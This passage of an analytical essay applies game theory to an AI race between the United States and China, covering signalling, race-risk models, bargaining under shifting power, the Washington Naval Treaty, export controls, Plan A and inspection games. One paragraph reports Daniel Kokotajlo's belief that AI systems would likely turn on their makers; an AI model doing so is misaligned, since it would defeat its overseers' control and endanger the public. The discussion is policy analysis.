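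With d at 1.2, all costs equally likely and m at 0.01, a race is certain without talk. With talk, there is about a 63% chance that neither state arms and about a 12% chance that both do. In the remaining 24% or so of cases, a very tough state arms against a normal one that trusted it. If m falls to 0.001, the chance that neither arms rises to 85%. This equilibrium requires m to be below about 0.08, so it does not exist at the original m of 0.1, where being ahead is too tempting for talk to work.

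A state that wants to exploit its rival's restraint says dove because the rival is then more likely to stay unarmed. In the example with m at 0.01, the rival stays unarmed about 80% of the time if the state says dove and 5% of the time if it says hawk. But most states that say dove and then arm do not want to exploit anyone. Those with costs between 0.01 and 0.15 would stay unarmed if they were sure the other side would too. They arm because about one in six states that say dove is very tough. A government that breaks a friendly promise may therefore be acting out of fear, but its victim cannot tell whether the motive was fear or exploitation.

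Baliga and Sjöström find historical parallels for each strategy. Britain was a sincere dove when Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, which Germany refused. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the categories but do not test the theory, since almost any negotiation would fit one of them.

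The equilibrium is also delicate. In the example, a state with a cost of 0.18 does less than 1% better by saying hawk than by saying dove and arming, a difference too fine for any cabinet to calculate. There is also always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are more pessimistic. In their model, even minor misperceptions can prevent cooperation, and in many situations talking beforehand does not restore it. If each state would gain a lot by striking first, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, where Baliga and Sjöström agree that talk is useless.

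Statements may be more informative when the listener can do more than give in or stand firm. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, notes that a state that comes to see another as hostile may build arms, look for new allies or attack first. In a model that allows these responses, statements alone can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. A threatening remark may provoke a damaging reaction, so a government that avoids making one gives some evidence about what it wants.

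### Signals that cost something

A state could instead do something that would be too expensive for a state with bad intentions. For the signal to separate trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones, it has to satisfy two conditions:

- a trustworthy state gains at least as much from being believed as the signal costs it;
- an untrustworthy state gains no more from being believed than the signal costs it.

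The second condition is hard to meet. A trustworthy state can be modelled with the stag hunt payoffs from the numerical race, and an untrustworthy one with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If the trustworthy state is believed, both sides show restraint instead of racing, and its payoff rises from 2 to 6. If the untrustworthy state is believed, it can race alone, and its payoff rises from 3 to 8. The untrustworthy state would therefore give up as much as 5 to be believed, while the trustworthy state would give up at most 4, so simply burning money doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. The signal has to hurt the untrustworthy state more, for instance by exposing it to a risk that it dislikes more than a trustworthy state would.

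Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

A two-round version of the numerical race shows how this might work. Suppose each state thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single round everyone would race, because a trustworthy state needs to be 60% sure that the other is trustworthy before it will hold back. Now suppose the payoffs are divided between two rounds. Trustworthy states hold back in the first round, and do so again in the second only if both held back in the first. Untrustworthy states race from the start.

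Two trustworthy states can identify each other and show restraint throughout if the first round carries between 41% and about 62% of the payoffs. Below 41%, an untrustworthy state does better by behaving well at first and exploiting its rival in the second round. Above about 62%, a trustworthy state will not risk showing restraint. If initial trust is only 10%, the first round has to carry between 19% and 24%. As in Watson's model of partnerships, a suspicious pair should start small, though here there is also a lower limit on the first round's share.

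Yoder and Haynes (2020) similarly say that a signal must be costly enough to be credible but not so costly that it is too risky to send. They tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Their subjects faced no threat to national survival, however, and a government might find even a well-chosen first step too dangerous.

Kydd applies the theory to Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Giving up those divisions would have been a greater loss to an expansionist government than to one that only wanted to be safe, because invading Western Europe would have required them.

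### "Demonstrating Restraint"

Such a signal is harder to send if one state is about to become far stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten the survival of other countries. By "restraint" they mean not abusing a lead, whereas elsewhere in the debate the word means going more slowly. They want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking before the United States gains the advantage. A credible promise would also make coming second less terrible. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, it would lower d, which can stop fear from spreading even if nobody learns anything about anyone's motives.

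In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, its rival decides whether to attack, and if there is no attack the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to abuse it. Suppose that abuse is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that a war would cost each side 4. A restrained leader would pay up to 4 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 14, because it would avoid the war and also win the prize. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal:

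| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise | Holds it back if the penalty is at least 10 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | None |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | None |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party | Holds it back if the payment is at least 10 |

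None of the four normally separates the two types. When tied hands or a reducible cost work, both types send the same signal and keep their word, because they no longer gain from breaking it. The rival can therefore rely on the commitment without ever finding out which type it faces.

Separation is possible in one special case, where an aggressive leader dislikes leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. Such a leader reveals itself if it prefers an immediate war to giving its word, whether it would later break it or keep it. With the numbers above, the penalty for breaking its word would have to be at least 14, and the loss from leaving its advantage unused at least 4. Even then, the signal that identifies the aggressive state would also start a war with it.

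Patell and Guest see two further obstacles. In the "power shift problem", a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might no longer be able to. In the "type shift problem", a restrained government may not stay restrained. If abuse would cost the rival 40, the rival attacks once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance (4/40) that the leader will turn aggressive and act on it. However, a penalty of more than 10 would deter even a leader that had turned aggressive, so changing motives are mainly a problem for commitments that depend on good intentions.

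Some of their proposals use existing institutions. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike. The wording would matter, because one earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An automated strike might involve no military personnel and be over sooner, so a bill with the same wording might not cover it. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also alarm a rival, who might take them as a sign that such weapons are coming.

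Other proposals are much more speculative. The United States could house a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after an attack. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, provided nobody could trick them. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely at present to accept such limits on its sovereignty, and they are not sure it should.

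The outlook is better when the rival also doubts that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that such an advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it. In the example, the rival would then accept a 40% rather than a 10% chance that the United States would abuse the advantage. An imperfect signal that lowered its suspicion from 60% to 35% would be enough to prevent an attack.

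### Doubt about capability

States can also be unsure how strong their rivals are, and learning more about this can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e measures the hostility between teams.

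For two teams, the winner's safety level in equilibrium depends on what they know. In each case it cannot exceed 1:

- μ / 2e if neither team knows any capability, including its own;
- its own capability divided by (1 + e) if each team knows only its own;
- its lead over the other team divided by e if both capabilities are public.

These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Hostility (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither known | Own known | Both known |
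|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners. A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if their capabilities are close. Making capabilities public still reduces the danger in the third row of the table, where hostility is moderate and capability counts for less.

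In this model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a measure of how decisive a small lead is. When decisiveness is 0 the race is a coin toss, and as it rises the better performer becomes certain to win. The paper finds that a more decisive race is usually more dangerous. In its main illustration, where hostility is 0.9, making capabilities public reduces the danger when decisiveness is below 6 and increases it above 6. At 6, a state that is level with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of its safety. However, the harm from making capabilities public may be small. For the same hostility and capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not capabilities are public.

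Publicity can discourage risk-taking by revealing that states are far apart, since the weaker one then has little reason to take risks. It can also encourage risk-taking by revealing that they are close, since both then cut corners to win. Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology races, also finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

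Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the first effect with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of real Soviet strength might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead, so mistaken fear explains the start of the build-up better than its size.

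Their example of two close rivals is the United States and the Soviet Union during the satellite launches of 1957 and 1958. Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent. Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite, and the United States launched its own four months later.

A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent accordingly. If an AI race follows the same course, two powers that want to reassure each other by disclosing their capabilities should do so early, because the same disclosure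 near the end could show them that they are nearly level.

Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to achieve, but neither model includes agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when states can make agreements, information sometimes benefits both sides, because each can make its own conduct depend on the other's.

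## Bargaining when power is unequal or shifting

Two states that would both accept an agreement still have to settle its terms. The basic game has only one form of joint restraint, worth C to each side. A real agreement could limit chips or training runs, last for two years or twenty, and allow one side more than the other. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* points out that almost every attempt at cooperation between states, whatever the subject, begins with a dispute over terms.

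### The bargaining range

Suppose the two leading powers are competing for a prize worth 10, such as the income and influence from a new technology. If both race, the leader expects to win 60% of it. Each state loses 2 to the expense and danger of racing, so the race is worth 4 to the leader and 2 to the follower. If they divide the prize without racing, they have 10 to share instead of 6. Any division that gives the leader between 4 and 8 leaves both better off than the race.

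Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the term "bargaining range" for the deals that both states prefer to fighting. If one state would win a prize worth 1 with probability p, and fighting would cost it a and its rival b, the range for its share runs from p − a to p + b. The width of the range is the total cost of fighting, so a range exists whenever fighting costs something. On this view, rational states that can divide the prize are never in Deadlock, and the puzzle is why they ever fail to agree.

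The range moves with the leader's strength:

| Leader's expected share of the prize | Race is worth to leader | Race is worth to follower | Leader's share in deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 3 to 7 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 4 to 8 |
| 70% | 5 | 1 | 5 to 9 |
| 90% | 7 | −1 | 7 to 10 |

A leader that expects more than 70% of the prize would rather race than accept equal shares. An agreement that treats both sides alike is possible only between states of roughly equal strength.

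The argument assumes that states do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize, but being first to AGI looks indivisible. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or take turns, and notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) takes this argument further in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A lottery that gave the leader a 60% chance of the whole prize would be worth 6 to the leader and 4 to the follower, more than either expects from racing, but whoever lost the draw would have no reason to honour the result.

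### Hidden strength

Both states may expect to win. In the example, the bargaining range disappears if the shares they expect add up to more than 140%. Fearon argues that rational states with the same information would not disagree like this, so each must know something the other does not, perhaps about its own laboratories. They could share what they know, but each gains by appearing stronger than it is.

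Suppose the leader makes a single offer. It thinks the follower is probably weak, in which case a race is worth 2 to the follower. But the follower may have a secret programme that would win it 60% of the prize, making a race worth 4 to the follower and 2 to the leader. An offer of 4 is safe and leaves the leader with 6. An offer of 2 leaves the leader with 8 if the follower is weak, but starts a race if the follower is strong. The low offer is better for the leader on average if it is more than two thirds sure that the follower is weak, so a leader that is 70% sure would make the low offer and accept a 30% risk of a race.

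A strong follower can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement to get 4 instead of 2. It could show the leader its secret programme, but that might give away the advantage. Even so, a race breaks out only if the follower is strong. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues more generally that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for conflict, so whether conflict breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

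### Holding out for better terms

States can also know exactly how strong the other is and still disagree about which deal to choose. Suppose the payoffs in the example recur every year and only two deals are available. One gives each state 5, while the other gives the leader 7 and the follower 3. Each state would rather accept its worse deal than race forever, since the leader would get 5 instead of 4 and the follower 3 instead of 2. But each would get 2 more a year if the other gave way first.

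Fearon's 1998 article treats such a standoff as a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting but hopes the other will concede first. If both states discount the future by 10% a year and do not settle at once, his method gives an average wait of ten years, or twenty if the rate is 5%. Patient states wait longer because they care more about the terms they will have to live with and less about another year's delay.

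States settle sooner when the race is more dangerous. If each state lost 4 a year from racing instead of 2, the average wait at a 10% discount rate would fall to about three years. States also settle sooner if the gains from cooperation will not last long. When a race is near its end, they therefore have less reason to haggle, but also less time to punish a breach.

These waits depend on the assumption that only two deals are possible. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives way immediately, and bargaining theory has no clear answer once states can offer compromises.

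The terms also affect whether a deal will last. Suppose a state that cheats collects 8 for one year before the other discovers it, and both then race for good. Each state keeps its word only if another year is likely enough:

| Leader's share | Follower's share | Chance of another year the leader needs | Chance the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 3 | 25% | 83% |

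The 6–4 division is the easiest of the three to enforce because it is closest to what each state could expect from a race. Very unequal terms tempt the follower to cheat, while equal terms tempt the leader.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* finds this kind of hard bargaining in the early Cold War. In a memo of June 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". This gave the United States bargaining power that Dulles did not want to give up for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials preferred the arms race to any conceivable agreement. Fearon thinks they found the race costly but expected better terms if they held out.

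Once satellites made it possible to count missiles from space, the United States and the Soviet Union began serious talks on the first Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty agreement, SALT I. Their main disputes were over the number and placement of missile defences and over which offensive missiles to count. Enforcement still matters in arms control, because states that expect to be unable to enforce a deal do not bargain seriously over its terms and may settle for vague declarations instead. The vagueness of the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing is consistent with doubts about enforcement, but the dialogue would also be vague if either government did not want a limit.

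### When one side is falling behind

More information does not always make agreement easier. Powell points out that in the 1930s Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. He therefore asks why states that know everything about each other might still fight, and identifies rapid shifts of power as one reason.

A model with two periods shows the mechanism. The prize is worth 1 in each period. A declining state would win a fight today with probability p, and fighting costs it c per period. Victory settles both periods, so the winner keeps the second prize as well. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the second period. Fighting today is therefore worth

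(p − c)(1 + δ).

The rising state can try to buy peace. Today it can give up the whole prize, worth 1, but no more. By the second period, the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen by Δ. The rising state will then offer only what its rival could still get by fighting, p − Δ − c. It can promise more today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise. Peace is therefore worth at most

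1 + δ(p − Δ − c).

The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than peace, which simplifies to

δΔ > 1 − p + c.

Consider a declining state whose current chance of winning a war is p = 0.8, with a war cost of c = 0.1 per period and a discount factor of δ = 0.9. It attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.33. If the chance will fall by 0.4, attacking is worth 1.33 and peace at most 1.27, so the state attacks even though both it and its rival know that a peaceful division could leave each of them better off.

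With p = 0.6, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.56, to almost zero. Its second-period payoff would then be slightly negative, meaning that the rising state could extort more than the prize by threatening war. If the declining state could lose no more than the prize, it would not attack, because receiving the whole prize today is worth 1 and war is worth only 0.95. The problem is therefore worse for a state that is far ahead today, because one period's concessions cannot make up for what it stands to lose.

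Smaller shifts are enough to cause war if the contest continues for many periods. In Powell's own version, the declining state makes the offers, which favours peace, but a fall of more than 11 percentage points still leads to war if fighting destroys a tenth of the prize and the states are very patient. The rising state can compensate its rival only in the period before the shift, but the rival's loss continues in every later period.

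In Powell's argument, an "attack" can be any costly way of locking in an advantage before it disappears, and he also applies the argument to coups and civil wars. In a race, the leader could attack by refusing to slow down and trying to win while it is still ahead. Suppose a pause would let the follower draw level, cutting the leader's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5. The leader would only just accept this in the two-period model, but a patient leader facing many periods would not.

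Sometimes the concession itself shifts power. Czechoslovakia lost its border defences along with the territory it had to give Germany under the Munich Agreement of 1938. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, a state gives way without a fight if each concession strengthens its rival only slightly, but fights if a single concession would cause a large enough jump in the rival's strength. By this reasoning, the state ahead in the race might agree to sell its rival a few more chips each year, but not to hand over a method that could decide it.

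In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) class Germany and Japan as weak but rising states that went to war in the Second World War. They object that Fearon's and Powell's models instead predict that rising states will keep the peace, because they gain by waiting. The follower in a race may therefore be less willing to wait than these models suggest.

### What to freeze

An agreement can avoid the problem of shifting power by keeping relative strength constant, but this is less simple than it sounds. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 60.

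- If they freeze the ratio at 5 to 3 and the leader grows to 1,000 units, the follower may have 600. Their relative strength stays the same, but the gap has grown from 40 units to 400.
- If they freeze the gap at 40 units, the follower may have 960. The leader has kept its lead on paper and lost nearly all of it in practice.
- If they set a date for parity, the follower has something to look forward to, but the leader becomes a declining state on a published timetable. Its temptation to break the agreement grows as the date approaches.

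A lead measured in months has a further weakness: as progress speeds up, the same gap may leave less time to respond.

Freezing the ratio of the powers' capabilities best preserves today's bargain, provided those capabilities are the ones that make a state strong. A follower that expects to catch up without an agreement will see the freeze as a permanent loss. The leader may also object if it thinks it could pull further ahead.

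### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies. They stopped building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and scrapped many that they already had or were building. The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio between the first three was 5:5:3.

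In the negotiations, Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage because its planners believed that a fleet of that size could defeat an American attack across the Pacific and that one of 60% could not. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered 60%. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Japan would accept 60% if it had to, so Hughes held firm. Japan accepted in return for keeping its new battleship *Mutsu* and for an American and British promise not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. Knowing the lowest share Japan would accept helped the United States reach an agreement, largely on American terms.

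All three naval powers had reason to settle. Japan was spending nearly a third of its government's budget on its navy. The United States could have outbuilt the other two, but Congress was unlikely to pay for it. The deal saved all three a lot of money and limited battleship numbers for almost fifteen years.

The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and it set no total for destroyers or submarines. The powers therefore shifted their competition to cruisers, building many just under the 10,000-ton limit. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits, largely because Britain and the United States wanted different kinds of cruiser. The London treaty of 1930 set totals for all three types. It allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage across these types but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, and many Japanese naval officers considered these terms a humiliation.

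Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded parity at new talks in London, walked out in January 1936 when the others refused, and was free of the treaty's limits at the end of that year. The ratio had held partly because the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed. In March 1934, Congress authorised the navy to build up to the limits, so Japan's relative strength was about to fall even if it stayed in the treaty. But Japanese politics had changed too. The army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and officers who had opposed the ratio from the start had gained control of naval policy.

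Without a treaty, Japan faced an opponent with far greater industrial capacity. In 1940, Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet had about 70% of the American tonnage in late 1941 and would have only about 30% by 1944. An American oil embargo gave Japan another reason not to wait. Monteiro and Debs class Japan as a rising state, which it was over the interwar period as a whole. But in December 1941, its naval strength relative to the United States, which was the balance that mattered to its admirals, was about to decline steeply, much as in Powell's model.

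### The American lead and export controls

The United States currently leads in AI, mainly because it has more advanced chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei produces will have only 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls on exports to China would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic thinks democracies need a safe lead to obtain favourable terms.

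The bargaining model partly supports this. If the leader's expected share rises from 60% to 70%, the least it will accept rises from 4 to 5 and the most it can obtain rises from 8 to 9. But while the lead is still growing, the follower is the declining state. China would then have less reason to wait for an agreement and more reason to build its own chips whatever the expense, obtain American ones illegally or, in the extreme case, attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mainly for this kind of reason. If Washington relaxed the controls first, the United States would be the declining state instead.

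Amodei's plan to seek China's cooperation while keeping the export controls would offer Beijing a safer race, but no larger share of the prize. Beijing might still accept it, because if both states stopped racing and kept the shares they expected, the leader would get 6 instead of 4 and the follower 4 instead of 2. But this assumes the leader would not later use its lead to take the rest, which a follower that stayed behind could do little to stop.

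### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes nearly the opposite in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, set out its principles in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, which would make the models' safety easier to check and "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier". If the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since it began, so that neither could restart the race with far more computing power than before.

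In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan confuses a shared interest with a bargain that both sides have reason to accept. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would appeal to Beijing, but he thinks Washington would refuse both. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment". Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international scheme that exposed secret research and weakened the Party. Friedman concludes that verification cannot create a bargaining range if one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable.

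Fearon's theory leaves out the costs of the agreement itself, and so seems to imply that a range must exist because racing is costly. If inspections and lost secrecy cost each state 2, the states have only 6 left to share, which equals the total value of the race to them, and the range vanishes. This supports Friedman's point about sovereignty, but it also means that less intrusive verification could reopen the range. Satellites made it worthwhile to negotiate how many missiles each side would have under SALT I, though they did not settle the numbers.

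In an interview that predates Friedman's criticism, Kokotajlo gives reasons why Washington might accept a smaller lead. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. He also fears that whoever controlled superintelligence could end American democracy. If he is right, winning the race is worth much less to the United States than it appears, and the country would lose less by giving up its lead. This argument will not persuade a president who thinks the danger is small.

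Kokotajlo also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. That would make it safer for the United States to go first, but only while China remained dependent.

Destroying the new data centres would undo only part of the shift in power, because China could not unlearn the research American companies had published during the agreement. Suppose this knowledge reduced the leader's expected share from 60% to 50%. If the agreement collapsed, the race would be worth 3 to each state instead of 4 to the leader and 2 to the follower, even after both had destroyed every new chip.

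In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader called instead for strict limits on who may see new research, because a sufficiently efficient algorithm might make giant data centres unnecessary. The reader conceded that keeping such knowledge from foreign powers would encourage them to invest more in AI. Another asked what would keep both governments to the deal if each had such an algorithm and could run it in secret.

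Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could withdraw, including conditional relief from export controls. In Powell's terms, the advantage of such small, reversible changes is that no single concession shifts power very far.

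### Paying with discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader keeps its lead but shares some of its knowledge. In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and may cause an accident that harms both. It may also produce a useful discovery, and each discovery has some chance of leading to transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

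Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader discovers transformative AI, it does not share it. If either side breaks the bargain, both race. The leader is certain to come first and faces fewer accidents, while the follower gets tested technology without paying for research.

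If the prize is large and even ordinary discoveries are valuable, a bargain requires a gap between leader and follower that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower one discovery behind would rather try to win. When the gap is two discoveries, both states accept the bargain. When it is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind may give up without any bargain.

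Higher stakes can make the bargain possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing in this example from 4 to 1, the leader no longer shares, whatever the size of the gap, because it has less to fear from a race.

If the leader paid the follower to stay out of the race, the gap between them would grow until the follower could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then stop paying. The follower can foresee this, so it may refuse the money from the start. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the follower stays close enough to re-enter the race. This solves Powell's commitment problem because the sharing itself keeps relative power constant.

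In one extension of the model, the bargain can hold even if the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing research. The follower may decide that cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are likely and damaging.

Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts contained no such exchange. The states without weapons insisted on it, and several were close enough to building a bomb that Washington and Moscow took them seriously. Some studies find that help with civilian nuclear technology makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons, but the prospect of that help persuaded some states to join the treaty.

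China would have to give up far more under this bargain than under a joint slowdown, because it would stop competing for transformative AI while the United States continued. If China were only a few months behind, it might prefer to keep competing. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants might make China more willing to accept such terms, but it could also leave the United States with no reason to offer them.

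## What inspectors must see and what inspection gives away

Most agreements to slow a race can hold only if each state has some way of checking on the other, though Stafford and Trager's bargain can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot see what the follower is doing.

Verification lets each state make its restraint depend on the other's. Each can hold back as long as it finds no violation and race again once it finds one. Verification does not change the four payoffs of the basic game.

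Inspectors can be good enough to deter cheating even if they miss more than half of all violations. In the numerical prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats unnoticed gets 8 instead of 6. If the other side notices, both go back to racing at once and the cheat gets 3. Cheating therefore gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails. If the chance of detection is x, the expected gain from cheating is 2(1 − x) − 3x, or 2 − 5x, which is negative once x is above 40%.

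### The inspection game

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies of this problem in the early 1960s. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, define an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may want to violate. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the general threshold for compliance. If a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, it complies when the chance of detection exceeds d / (b + d).

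Inspections also cost something. Suppose that each one finds a violation 80% of the time and costs the inspecting state 0.1 in money and friction. Every year that state decides whether to inspect, and its rival decides whether to cheat, without either seeing the other's choice. If the rival always complied, inspecting would be a waste. But if nobody inspected, the rival would cheat, and inspecting would be worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both states choose at random:

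- The inspecting state inspects half the time. The overall chance of detection is then 40%, and the rival gains nothing on average by cheating.
- The rival cheats about 6% of the time. Detection lets the inspecting state race too and get 3 instead of 0.8, and at this rate of cheating the expected benefit of an inspection just equals its cost.

In this game, harsher punishment leads to fewer inspections but doesn't reduce cheating. If the rival lost 8 instead of 3 when caught, the inspecting state would inspect only a quarter of the time, and the rival would still cheat 6% of the time. Less burdensome inspections would reduce cheating.

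The inspecting state can do better by committing in advance, which Avenhaus calls inspector leadership. If it binds itself to inspect slightly more than half the time, its rival does best by always complying. The inspecting state then loses about 0.05 a year to inspections, whereas without the commitment it loses about 0.3 a year on average, mostly through undetected cheating. A treaty that fixes the number of inspections can provide this commitment.

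Inspection dates must still be unpredictable. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. In Avenhaus's model, the fines should have covered the cost. Avenhaus suggests they fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before any checks began.

### False alarms

Inspectors can also report a violation that never happened. If the other side believes them, two states that both kept their word may start racing again. False alarms weaken the reason to comply, because a state that may suffer the punishment anyway has less to lose by cheating. If a false alarm happens with probability α and ends the agreement, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6α.

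A more sensitive test usually catches more cheats and raises more false alarms. The table compares three invented settings, with each state checking the other once a year.

| Setting | Violations detected | False alarms | Detection needed | Chance that an agreement both states keep lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 35% | 1% | 41% | 82% |
| Middle | 60% | 3% | 42% | 54% |
| Strict | 90% | 15% | 49% | 4% |

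The lenient setting does not deter cheating, but the strict one would almost certainly destroy an honest agreement. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector does best to announce the lowest false-alarm rate at which the other side still complies.

States can improve on this by treating an alarm as a reason to look again. If they act only when two independent checks at the strict setting both find a violation, they detect 81% of violations and the false alarm rate falls to about 2%. An honest agreement then has a 63% chance of lasting ten years. Two strict checks therefore catch more violations and raise fewer false alarms than one check at the middle setting. However, the checks must be independent, since two teams that rely on the same faulty sensor will make the same mistake. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could ask the other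 about ambiguous activities before accusing it of a breach.

### The conflict between transparency and security

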